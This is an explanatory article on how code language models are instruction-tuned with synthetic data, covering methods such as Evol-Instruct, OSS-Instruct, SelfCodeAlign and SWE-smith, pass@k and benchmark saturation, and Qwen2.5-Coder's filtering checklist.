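# Synthetic instruction data and preference optimisation for code language models

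## How a code model becomes an assistant

A code language model is a neural network that writes computer programs a few characters at a time. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large collection of source code and related text. The resulting base model can continue a program that somebody has begun, but it has had little training in doing what a user asks. It learns to do this through further training on requests paired with answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model.

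Professional programmers sometimes write those pairs, but more often another language model does. Requests, answers or both that come from a language model are called synthetic instruction data, and the model that supplies them is called the teacher model. Developers usually remove the weaker examples, either by having a model score them against a checklist or by running the code. Some then add preference optimisation, a further stage of training on pairs of programs in which one is better than the other. All of this costs much less than hiring experts. However, the synthetic tasks may repeat questions from the test later used to measure the model, the tuning may weaken skills that its data never exercises, and the model may learn the teacher's bad habits along with its good answers.

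### Continuing a text and answering a request

Take the sentence "Write a Python function that returns the longest word in a list." On the web such a sentence often sits in an exercise sheet, and a base model may well continue it as one:

```
If two words are equally long, return the first.
Then write a function that returns the shortest word.
```

An instruction-tuned model, given the same sentence, would normally produce the program:

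```python
def longest_word(words):
    return max(words, key=len)
```

Both outputs are invented, but the contrast is typical. The base model can often write this function too if the prompt looks like the top of a file in which the function comes next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI code model, this way in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each prompt contained a function's first line and its docstring, the short description that Python programmers put beneath that line. Codex tended to continue past the end of the function and start others, so the researchers cut off its output wherever a new function, class or similar statement began.

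Both kinds of model produce text by the same mechanism. Software splits the text into tokens, short chunks such as `return` or `max`, and the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. Base training minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$. A true next token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the model was most wrong. The quantities are very large. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, put the training data of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models at more than 5.5 trillion tokens.

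Prediction from left to right suits a programmer who is typing at the end of a file. When the cursor is in the middle, the model needs to infill, which means writing the missing code from what comes before and after it. In the function above, for example, the model might have to write `words, key=len` given everything up to `max(` and the closing bracket after the gap. Developers can teach this without changing the network's architecture. In *Code Llama*, which describes a family of code models from Meta, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) cut training documents at two random points and moved the middle piece to the end, using special marker tokens to show which piece was which. The model then predicted the rearranged document from left to right. They did this to about 90% of the eligible documents for the models meant to infill. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and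 colleagues (2026) found that instruction tuning weakened this skill in most of the models they compared.

An instruction-tuned model also needs a marked boundary between the request and its answer. A chat template provides this with a fixed pattern of marker tokens around the parts of a conversation. Typically, one marker opens the developer's general instructions, another opens the user's request, and a third opens the answer. When somebody uses the model, the software puts the request into the template, and the model continues the text after the last marker, as it would continue any other document.

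Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training that fills that place. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the usual loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The sum runs over only the answer's tokens, so the model reads the request but is not trained to predict it. Answers in the training data normally finish with an end marker, which teaches the model to stop, something Codex did not do reliably. The quality of the pairs matters a great deal because the formula does not measure whether the program works. If an answer contains a bug, SFT makes the bug more probable along with the rest of the answer.

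### Why code is easier to check than most text

Good pairs are expensive to get from people. Rozière and colleagues note that collecting them for coding tasks "requires input from professional developers", whose time costs more than that of the general annotators who can judge, for example, whether a reply is polite. Meta's existing instruction data held few coding examples, and the team generated more by machine:

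1. They prompted Llama 2, a general language model, for 62,000 interview-style programming questions, and about 52,000 remained once they had removed exact duplicates.
2. For each question, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote unit tests (short programs that run a function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones) and ten candidate solutions.
3. They ran the tests on the candidates and kept the first solution that passed.

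About 14,000 questions, a little over a quarter of the original set, ended up with a solution. No programmer had to mark the answers, because running the programs provided a signal of their quality. This signal is called execution feedback. It is not available for text such as a summary or a letter, which a person has to read and judge.

Even for code, comparing a program with a reference solution is a poor substitute for running it, because two programs can look quite different and do the same job. Chen and colleagues checked this with BLEU, a standard measure of how far two texts share runs of words. The BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily, so a higher score did not reliably indicate a correct program. Because running unknown code can be dangerous, they built a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a harmful program could not reach the host computer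 or the network.

Execution feedback is only as reliable as the tests, and it requires code that can run. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) also points out both limits. In Meta's recipe, one model wrote both the tests and the solutions, so a wrong program would pass if the model misread the question the same way both times.

### Counting the programs that pass

The standard measure of a code model is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests for a task. Drawing exactly $k$ programs and looking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute

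$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which they then average over all tasks. The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ programs that contain only failures.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three of them pass. For $k=1$, the fraction of choices that contain only failures is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.3. For $k=5$, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The fraction is 21/252, or one twelfth, so pass@5 is about 0.92. Treating 0.3 as the chance of success on each try and computing $1-(1-0.3)^5$ gives 0.83, but this estimator is biased and on average too low.

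A large gap between pass@1 and pass@100 means that the model can find a right answer but not reliably. The main Codex model of 2021 solved 28.8% of its test tasks with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is useful only if there is a way to pick a correct program out of the hundred. Tests can do that, which is a large part of their appeal for building training data. The best sampling settings also depend on the number of tries. For one mid-sized Codex model, pass@1 was highest with little randomness and pass@100 with much more, since variety helps only when there are many tries.

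### The standard benchmarks and their age

Most experiments on instruction data for code report results on a few public benchmarks, each a set of tasks with tests. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 Python functions to complete, with an average of 7.7 tests each. The team wrote the tasks by hand because Codex was trained on code from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers, with three tests each.

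With so few tests, wrong programs can pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a function that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, yet it passed every HumanEval test. Their framework, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT for awkward inputs, alters these automatically to make many more, and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests a task. Across 26 models, it lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on $k$. Two open models that had not ranked above ChatGPT on HumanEval did so on HumanEval+. MBPP+ extends MBPP in the same way, with 35 times as many tests. Adding tests does not make a vague task clearer, though. The `longest_word` function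 above crashes on an empty list, and the request does not specify what should happen in that case.

BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that use a wide range of software libraries. In one version the model completes a function, and in another it follows a written request. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so that testers can limit an evaluation to problems newer than a model's training data. One DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, which suggests that it had probably trained on older ones. Jain and colleagues also found that some models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench.

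In late 2026 these benchmarks are of little help in ranking the strongest models, though this is least certain for BigCodeBench. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its observed ceiling and their differences are within the statistical noise, and they name HumanEval as a familiar example. LiveCodeBench is now saturated too. On 1 September 2026 the top ten models on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard scored between 87.9% and 90.5%, and with about a thousand problems, chance alone moves a score at that level by around one point. Vals AI, an evaluation firm, has stopped running the test on new releases. Its version has no problems from after 2025, so the problems' dates give less protection against leakage into training data with each new model. Another evaluation firm, Artificial Analysis, marks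 LiveCodeBench as a legacy test in its list *AI Model Evaluations* and omits HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench. Omission is weak evidence of saturation and does not establish it for BigCodeBench. For coding the firm now uses tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 long command-line tasks, and FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to real projects on whether a maintainer would accept them. Newer tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) retired a software engineering benchmark that was only eighteen months old, partly because its tasks had leaked into training data.

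Although the older scores are dated, they can still be used to compare a model before and after a stage of training. The effects of instruction tuning on these scores are uneven. In 2023, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 48.8% on HumanEval as a base model and 41.5% after instruction tuning. In 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 61.6% to 88.4% on the same benchmark, but only from 76.9% to 83.5% on MBPP. The two models had different bases and training recipes, so the comparison is rough, but it does show that instruction tuning has no fixed benefit. Because Qwen2.5-Coder gained much more on HumanEval than on MBPP, it is also unclear how much of its improvement reflects general skill and how much reflects familiarity with a style of question.

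### The order of the stages

A typical recipe has four stages after base training. First, a teacher model writes programming tasks and answers. Filters then remove duplicates, answers that fail their tests, answers that a scoring model rates poorly and, ideally, anything that overlaps with a benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on the remaining data. The last stage is preference training, commonly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For code, test results can show which answer is better, and a language model can judge answers where no test will run. DPO derives from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward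 model scores highly.

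## WizardCoder and Magicoder, two ways for a model to write programming tasks

A teacher model can answer a programming task in seconds, but someone has to supply the task. Asking the model for a task thousands of times with the same prompt tends to produce a few familiar exercises, so pipeline designers have to vary the prompt to get a new task each time.

### From 175 seed tasks to Code Alpaca

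Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, varied the examples in the prompt. They started with a pool of 175 varied tasks that they wrote by hand. Each prompt showed GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, eight tasks from the pool, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. They added a new task to the pool only if its wording differed enough from that of every task already there. Later prompts mixed two machine-written tasks with six of the originals. GPT-3 then wrote an input, if the task needed one, and an output.

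The pool grew to about 52,000 tasks. One of the researchers checked a random 200 and found 92% of the tasks valid but only 58% of the outputs acceptable. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with a reference answer. The base model had scored so low because it tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give an answer at all.

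That experiment trained GPT-3 on examples it had generated itself. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to expand the same 175 tasks into 52,000 examples, then trained LLaMA 7B, a smaller model from Meta, on them. *Code Alpaca* (Chaudhary, 2023) replaced the seed tasks with programming tasks and generated 20,000 examples for less than $200.

All 20,000 tasks in the data descend from 21 seeds and one prompt template, as Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Magicoder*, so their range is narrow. Some are also very easy. *CodeAlpaca 20k*, a public copy of the data, includes a request for an array of the even numbers between 1 and 10, which takes one line of code. The pipeline also did not run the answers. In the same copy, the answer to a request for the height of a triangle multiplies one side by a sine and divides by another side, which gives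 a ratio instead of a length.

### Evol-Instruct makes existing tasks harder

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, kept Code Alpaca's tasks and had a model make them harder. Their method, Code Evol-Instruct, adapts a technique from general chat models. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo receives a task and a prompt that asks it to raise the difficulty a little, using one of five operations:

- add a constraint or requirement, in about ten more words;
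- replace a common requirement with a rarer and more specific one;
- add reasoning steps, if a few steps would have solved the original;
- include a piece of wrong code as a misleading reference;
- ask for stricter limits on running time or memory, though not often.

The same model then answers the new task. Here is how the `longest_word` request might change over two rewrites (the example is invented). It starts as:

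> Write a Python function that returns the longest word in a list.

Adding a constraint could give:

> Write a Python function that returns the longest word in a list. If several words are equally long, return the one that comes first alphabetically. Return None for an empty list.

Adding wrong code could then extend this with the line "The attempt below is wrong. Write a correct version." and the following function:

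```python
def longest_word(words):
    return sorted(words, key=len)[-1]
```

This plausible-looking attempt fails in two cases. Python's sort leaves equally long words in their original order, so when the longest words tie, the function returns whichever came last in the list. It also crashes if the list is empty. A correct version would use `return max(sorted(words), key=len, default=None)`. Unlike the original pair, this one trains a student model on a task with two special cases and an answer that handles both.

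Each round rewrites the whole set of tasks once, and the next round starts from the rewritten tasks. After each round, the team trained a model on the original data plus all the rewritten data so far, then tested it on a separate development set. The rule was to stop when the score dropped. With 400 MBPP problems as the development set, the score peaked after three rounds. The final 78,000 examples consist of the original 20,000 and slightly under 20,000 from each of the three rounds.

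Luo and colleagues' examples suggest that tasks rewritten to be harder are often just longer. One begins as a database query for all documents in the category "clothes". The first round excludes a brand, the next adds a price range, and the last adds two colours, a sort order and a limit of ten results. Anyone who can write the first query can probably write the last one. In another example, a Java program for a student database becomes a library system in the third round, so the rewriting also produced some variety by drifting off the subject.

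Training on the 78,000 examples raised StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter open model, from 33.6% to 57.3% on HumanEval and from 43.6% to 51.8% on MBPP. The 34-billion-parameter Python version of Code Llama went from 53.7% to 71.5% on HumanEval and from 56.2% to 61.2% on MBPP. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, StarCoder improved only from 26.0% to 29.2%.

### OSS-Instruct starts from real code

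A rewritten task can never get very far from its seed, and Code Alpaca had few kinds of seed. Wei and colleagues instead gave the teacher a different fragment of open-source code each time. They call this OSS-Instruct. The prompt asks the model to take inspiration from the fragment and write a self-contained programming problem together with a correct solution. Suppose that the fragment is this one, which is invented:

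```python
if row["status"] != "paid":
    overdue[row["customer"]] += float(row["amount"])
```

The teacher might turn it into a request for a function that reads a file of invoices and returns the customers who owe the most, with this answer:

```python
import csv
from collections import defaultdict

def top_debtors(path, n=3):
    owed = defaultdict(float)
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
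            if row["status"] != "paid":
                owed[row["customer"]] += float(row["amount"])
    return sorted(owed, key=owed.get, reverse=True)[:n]
```

The fragment does not have to be complete or even make sense alone, since it only needs to suggest a subject. In the *Magicoder* examples, a single line of shell script led to a Python task about error files, and part of a Java class with "bank" in its name led to a small banking application.

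The team took 80,000 fragments of one to fifteen lines, each from a different file. Half were Python, and the rest were split equally among eight other languages. They used gpt-3.5-turbo as the teacher and had about 75,000 examples after removing duplicates. They did not run the solutions, and they kept some that were visibly unfinished because removing about 7,000 of these lowered the HumanEval+ score from 55.5% to 54.9%. That difference is one task out of 164, so it shows only that the unfinished solutions did little harm.

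The resulting model, Magicoder-CL, is based on the 7-billion-parameter Python version of Code Llama. Training raised its score from 34.1% to 55.5% on HumanEval+ and its average across six other programming languages from 29.6% to 37.8%. WizardCoder's version of the same base model scored 40.9% on HumanEval+. Further training on an open Evol-Instruct dataset of 110,000 examples raised Magicoder's HumanEval+ score to 66.5%. The two methods seem to combine well, but GPT-4 wrote the second dataset, so the extra step also changed the teacher model and the amount of data.

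### StarCoder2-Instruct learns from its own tested answers

Both systems depended on OpenAI's models, whose terms of service may forbid using their output to train another model. Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, removed the outside teacher. An earlier version of their pipeline produced StarCoder2-Instruct, which learned only from tasks and answers that its own base model, StarCoder2-15B, had written. The later version works like this:

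1. The team extracted about five million documented Python functions from a large collection of open-source code. They removed near-duplicates, functions that failed an automatic type check and functions with poor descriptions, which left about 250,000.
2. The base model reads a function and lists the programming concepts in it, such as string manipulation or pattern matching.
3. It writes a new task from those concepts, at a randomly chosen level of difficulty. It no longer sees the function itself.
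4. It writes several answers to the task, each with its own tests.
5. A sandbox runs the tests, and the pipeline keeps one passing answer per task, chosen at random.

A base model can do these jobs because each prompt begins with worked examples and the model continues the pattern. The examples come from a set of 21 that the researchers prepared.

The main experiment trained CodeQwen1.5-7B, an Alibaba model, on 74,000 examples it had generated itself. This raised its HumanEval+ score from 45.7% to 67.1%. Gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. The model's score rose from 32.4% to 39.1% on DS-1000, from 21.8% to 23.4% on LiveCodeBench problems published since May 2023, and from 38.4% to 39.0% on CanItEdit, a test of changing existing code. On ClassEval, which asks for whole Python classes, the share of correct methods did not improve (52.8% before and 52.6% after).

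Wei and colleagues measured what the tests contribute by using a smaller set of seeds and changing only how the pipeline chose answers. About 24% of the model's answers passed their tests. Training on 15,600 passing answers gave a HumanEval+ score of 65.2%, compared with 61.6% for answers picked at random and 57.9% for answers that had all failed. Correctness therefore adds several points, but the failing answers alone produced about three fifths of the full improvement over the base model. Some of them were presumably correct and failed because of a faulty test. Even so, a large part of the gain seems to come from practice at answering requests, whether or not the program works.

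A program can also pass its test and still be wrong. One example task in the paper is to count the non-overlapping occurrences of a string, but the task description wrongly gives the count for `aba` in `abababa` as three instead of two. The answer counts overlapping occurrences and the test checks for three, so the program passes.

### Better tasks, a stronger teacher or more data

All four models below improved a great deal on HumanEval+ and much less on MBPP+. The figures for WizardCoder and Magicoder come from the *Magicoder* study, and those for CodeQwen come from *SelfCodeAlign*. The post-training scores for StarCoder2-Instruct, which was trained on about 50,000 examples, come from BigCode's model card.

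| Model | Base model | Examples | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder | StarCoder 15B | 78,000 | 29.3 → 45.1 | 46.1 → 50.6 |
| Magicoder-CL | Code Llama Python 7B | 75,000 | 34.1 → 55.5 | 45.4 → 52.6 |
| StarCoder2-Instruct | StarCoder2 15B | 50,000 | 37.8 → 63.4 | 53.1 → 61.2 |
| SelfCodeAlign | CodeQwen1.5 7B | 74,000 | 45.7 → 67.1 | 60.2 → 65.2 |

In every row, the gain on HumanEval+ is three to four times the gain on MBPP+. Qwen2.5-Coder shows a similar imbalance. But most ablations (experiments that change one part of a recipe) report results only on HumanEval or HumanEval+, where synthetic data looks best.

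Within the range these teams tried, the amount of data mattered least. In the *SelfCodeAlign* experiments, 15,600 and 27,700 randomly chosen answers gave the same score. Increasing the number of passing answers from 15,600 to 74,000 added 1.9 points, or three tasks. The *Magicoder* team also tried 75,000 pairs of comments and functions taken directly from open-source projects, to see whether real code would work as well as synthetic tasks. The HumanEval+ score stayed at the base model's 34.1%, and the average for other languages fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. Wei and colleagues suspect that real comments often do not match the code beneath them.

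In *WizardCoder*, a stronger teacher improved the students only slightly. Luo and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which scored 15 points higher on HumanEval. The 15-billion-parameter student improved from 59.8% to 62.2%, and the 34-billion-parameter one from 73.2% to 73.8%, a gain of one task. With a Code Llama model as the teacher, the larger student still reached 70.1%. In *Magicoder*, a student overtook its teacher. Code Llama reached 55.5% on HumanEval+ after training on 20,000 examples from Mixtral, a general-purpose open model that scored 39.6%. This matched the result from 75,000 GPT-3.5 examples. Code Llama had already been trained on a great deal of code, and a modest teacher was enough to make that knowledge usable.

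The gap in ability between teacher and student also seems to matter. In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei and colleagues had five base models generate data and trained them on each other's output. StarCoder2-3B, the weakest, reached 35.4% with its own data and 42.1% with data from the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Llama-3-8B did better with its own data (42.7%) than with data from StarCoder2-15B (40.2%), even though StarCoder2-15B was better at programming before training. The researchers attribute this to models learning more easily from answers close to what they would write anyway. That is plausible, but many of the differences amount to only a few tasks.

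The team's comparison with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, is also less decisive than it looks. Training on GPT-4o's answers to the 74,000 tasks that CodeQwen had written gave 65.9%, against 67.1% for CodeQwen's own answers, a difference of two benchmark tasks. The team also sampled several CodeQwen answers per task and used test runs to choose among them, but took a single unfiltered answer from GPT-4o. The experiment shows that sampling and testing can make up for a weaker teacher, but not how GPT-4o's answers would have done with the same filter.

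The concept step in *SelfCodeAlign* is probably the cleanest evidence on how to write programming tasks. The trained model scored 65.2% when the base model listed concepts before writing tasks, and 59.8% when it wrote them directly from a function, with the same teacher and seeds.

For Evol-Instruct, Luo and colleagues trained StarCoder separately on the data from each round, with roughly 20,000 examples every time:

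| Data | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Code Alpaca tasks | 45.7 |
| Round 1 | 56.1 |
| Round 2 | 53.0 |
| Round 3 | 54.3 |
| Round 4 | 51.2 |

The WizardCoder paper concludes that the gain comes mainly from the complexity of the examples, not their number. The jump in round 1 fits this, but the later rounds do not, since their tasks should be even harder and they gave lower scores. The gain may also come from a change in the model that wrote the answers. According to Chaudhary, text-davinci-003 wrote the answers in Code Alpaca, whereas the newer gpt-3.5-turbo answered the rewritten tasks. Round 1 therefore introduced both harder tasks and a different answer model, and the table cannot separate their effects.

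### Tree-of-Evolution and the comparison with millions of examples

Evol-Instruct follows one path from each seed and keeps the results regardless of quality. *Tree-of-Evolution* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) explores several paths and continues only the promising ones. It starts from 5,000 random code fragments. GPT-4o writes up to three tasks from each fragment, then up to three new versions of each surviving task, for three rounds in all.

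Each task's score is the sum of its difficulty, which a language model rates from 1 to 10, and its novelty. Novelty is the distance between the task's embedding and that of the most similar task among the hardest ones from other fragments. The teacher model is given the score of the task it is rewriting and has to match or beat it. A branch ends if the new version scores lower or is not among the best of its round. GPT-4o then answers the surviving tasks, and the pipeline does not run tests on the answers.

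This produced 75,000 examples, which the team used to train the Qwen2.5-Coder base models. They compared the resulting models with Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, which was trained on millions of examples. In each cell below, the Tree-of-Evolution score comes before Alibaba's.

| Size | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | BigCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
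| 1.5B | 66.5 / 66.5 | 59.3 / 59.4 | 17.3 / 13.0 | 34.2 / 32.5 |
| 7B | 80.5 / 84.1 | 69.8 / 71.7 | 34.4 / 34.1 | 41.4 / 41.0 |
| 14B | 82.3 / 87.2 | 74.9 / 72.8 | 43.1 / 43.4 | 45.5 / 48.4 |

Luo and colleagues describe this as comparable or superior performance. That is fair for the smallest model but generous for the other two, which score clearly lower on HumanEval+. Coming this close with a small fraction of the data is still striking.

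The comparison holds the base model constant, which matters a great deal because most of what these models know comes from base training. But the teacher and the training procedure differ, so the comparison cannot show that the tree caused the result. It also does not show that Alibaba's millions of additional examples were wasted. They may have taught things that four sets of mostly short Python tasks do not measure, such as other programming languages or longer conversations. The team also chose 75,000 examples after seeing how different amounts affected scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two of the benchmarks in the comparison, which gives their model a small advantage.

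A second experiment is more informative about task writing. The researchers ran OSS-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and their own method with the same seeds, teacher and 7-billion-parameter base model. The resulting models scored 72.0%, 77.4% and 80.5% respectively on HumanEval+, and 61.9%, 64.8% and 69.8% on MBPP+. With the teacher fixed, the way of writing tasks made a difference of about eight points on both benchmarks. However, the same seeds can produce different amounts of data. One pass of OSS-Instruct over 5,000 fragments yields 5,000 tasks, while a single tree can yield dozens.

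Differences of a few points may also be unreliable. When the team increased their dataset from about 60,000 to about 120,000 examples, HumanEval+ rose from 77.4% to 81.7% and then fell to 76.8%. That drop of about five points is larger than the three-point gap between their method and Evol-Instruct. Scores for the same model also vary between papers. The 15-billion-parameter WizardCoder scores 45.1% on HumanEval+ in *Magicoder* and 51.2% in *Tree-of-Evolution*.

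Surprisingly, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced better training data than GPT-4o. The student model scored 82.3% on HumanEval+ and 72.2% on MBPP+ when trained on Qwen's data, compared with 80.5% and 69.8% when trained on GPT-4o's. The Qwen teacher and the student came from the same model family, which is consistent with the idea that models learn best from text similar to their own.

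### From single functions to whole repositories

Almost all of these tasks fit on a page and require new code. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek et al., 2025) provides five million examples in this format, each with a solution, tests, the test results and quality ratings from a language model. Working programmers more often have to fix a fault in a project of many files, and finding the fault can take longer than repairing it. Training a model for this work requires a repository (the project's complete code), an environment in which the code runs, and tests that check whether the repair succeeded.

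Collecting such tasks from the history of real projects is slow, because each old version may need its own environment. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) instead set up a working project once and then broke it in many ways.

1. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files over many steps, installs a Python project and works out how to run its tests. A person checks the result.
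2. The pipeline introduces bugs. A language model may rewrite a function with a subtle mistake, or a script may make a mechanical change such as deleting a condition. Other bugs come from undoing an improvement that the project's developers once made, or from combining several smaller bugs.
3. The project's tests run again. A bug becomes a task only if at least one test that used to pass now fails.
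4. A language model writes a report of the problem, much as a user of the software might.

Suppose a booking program accepts cancellations up to and including the day before arrival, and the pipeline changes a `>=` to `>`. A test for cancelling one day ahead now fails. The agent gets a report that a customer could not cancel on the last permitted day, and has to find the comparison in the project and correct it.

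This order avoids the problem in the `aba` example. The correct code existed before the task, and the project's developers wrote the tests for their own purposes, so one model's misunderstanding cannot affect the task, the answer and the check together. The report can still be misleading, and a bug that no test covers never becomes a task.

The pipeline produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt a selection of them and kept about 5,000 successful runs, including the commands and edits made along the way. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model trained on these runs was therefore learning from Claude's way of working as well as its finished programs. The trained model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark that OpenAI has since retired.

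Later work relies even less on a teacher model. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), whose first author also led *Magicoder* and *SelfCodeAlign*, a single model plants bugs in real projects and learns to repair them, with test results as its reward. Commercial developers have moved in the same direction. Alibaba's Qwen team says it trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model for coding agents from early 2026, by synthesising executable tasks on a large scale and then applying reinforcement learning.

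## Qwen2.5-Coder and the filtering of synthetic examples

A language model can write millions of tasks and answers, more than people could read, so developers need automatic ways to decide which ones to keep. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in 2024 in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It is a useful case because its developers combined most of the filters then in use. Hui and colleagues describe each step of the process but omit several settings that determine which examples pass the filters.

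### From code snippets to candidate examples

The team trained CodeBERT, an older and much smaller code model, to recognise nearly 100 programming languages, then used it to sort the instruction data by language. They kept the examples in mainstream languages and randomly discarded some of those in rare languages. They also removed most examples without code, because too many of these made the tuned model worse at programming.

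A language model wrote new tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder's instruction data, each based on a GitHub snippet of at most 1,024 tokens, as in OSS-Instruct. A code model then wrote the answers, and a scoring model rated each pair of task and answer so that the team could drop the poor ones. The rest of the data came from public instruction datasets.

For less common languages, which have fewer examples to start from, the team set up a group of agents, each specialising in one language and primed with examples in it. The agents discussed new tasks and solutions, so a kind of exercise common in Java, for example, could lead to one in a language with little data. Each agent kept a record of what it had produced to avoid repeats. Hui and colleagues publish no sample discussions or measurements of this step, so it is hard to know whether it works better than asking one model to translate a task.

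### Nine criteria and one score

The team scored each pair of question and answer on nine criteria:

1. The question and answer are consistent with each other and correct.
2. They concern computing.
3. They are difficult enough.
4. The question or the answer contains code.
5. The code has no syntax errors or logical flaws.
6. The code has proper variable names and indentation and follows good practice.
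7. The code is clear, with meaningful names, proper comments and a consistent style.
8. The comments help to explain the code.
9. The example would help a student to learn basic coding concepts.

The checklist score is a weighted sum,

$$s = w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n,$$

where $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight that the team fixed in advance.

The weights matter a great deal, as two invented examples illustrate. The first task asks for the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty:

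```python
def average(numbers):
    # Add up the numbers, then divide by how many there are
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
```

The second asks for the length of the longest strictly rising sequence that can be made by deleting items from a list:

```python
from bisect import bisect_left

def f(a):
    t = []
    for x in a:
        i = bisect_left(t, x)
        t[i:i+1] = [x]
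    return len(t)
```

The first program is tidy but crashes on an empty list. The second is correct, but it has no comments and its names explain nothing. A scoring model might rate them like this, out of 10:

| Criterion | `average` | `f` | Equal weights | Weights favouring correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consistent and correct | 6 | 9 | 1/9 | 0.20 |
| 2. About computing | 10 | 10 | 1/9 | 0.05 |
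| 3. Difficulty | 1 | 8 | 1/9 | 0.20 |
| 4. Contains code | 10 | 10 | 1/9 | 0.05 |
| 5. Code correctness | 4 | 10 | 1/9 | 0.30 |
| 6. Good practice | 9 | 4 | 1/9 | 0.05 |
| 7. Clarity | 10 | 3 | 1/9 | 0.05 |
| 8. Comments | 9 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.05 |
| 9. Easy to learn from | 9 | 3 | 1/9 | 0.05 |

With equal weights, `average` gets 7.6 and `f` gets 6.3. With the other set, `average` gets 5.5 and `f` gets 7.9. If the cut-off were 7, the filter would keep the broken `average` and discard the working `f` under equal weights, and do the opposite under the other set.

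Equal weights would count some qualities twice, because the criteria overlap. Variable names count under both 6 and 7, comments under both 7 and 8, and correctness under both 1 and 5. Criteria 6 to 9 would make up four ninths of the total, and all of them favour code that would look good in a textbook. A terse repair to a large project may score badly even if it is what a working programmer needs. The difficulty criterion counters this preference, but a hard example that gains points there will often lose them under "easy to learn". Hui and colleagues do not publish the weights or the cut-off, so nobody outside Alibaba can tell how the team settled these conflicts.

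### Syntax checks and generated tests

The pipeline also parses every code snippet into a tree of expressions and statements, and drops any snippet that fails to parse. This catches syntax errors but not logic errors, so `average` would pass.

Self-contained code, such as the solution to an algorithm problem, then goes to a sandbox that supports several languages, which generates unit tests and runs them with a time limit. A test with an empty list would expose the fault in `average`, but tests with ordinary lists would miss it. The test generator partly relies on analysing sample code, so a fault in that code can end up in the expected results, much as in the `aba` example.

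Code that needs a database, a web page or other project files cannot run alone, so it skips the sandbox. The parser and the checklist score are the only checks the recipe describes for such examples.

### Two stages of fine-tuning, then preference training

Supervised fine-tuning had two stages. The first used tens of millions of examples that the team calls low-quality but diverse, and the second used millions of better ones. The second stage relied on a form of rejection sampling, in which a model wrote several answers to each request, a language model scored them, and only the best went into the training data.

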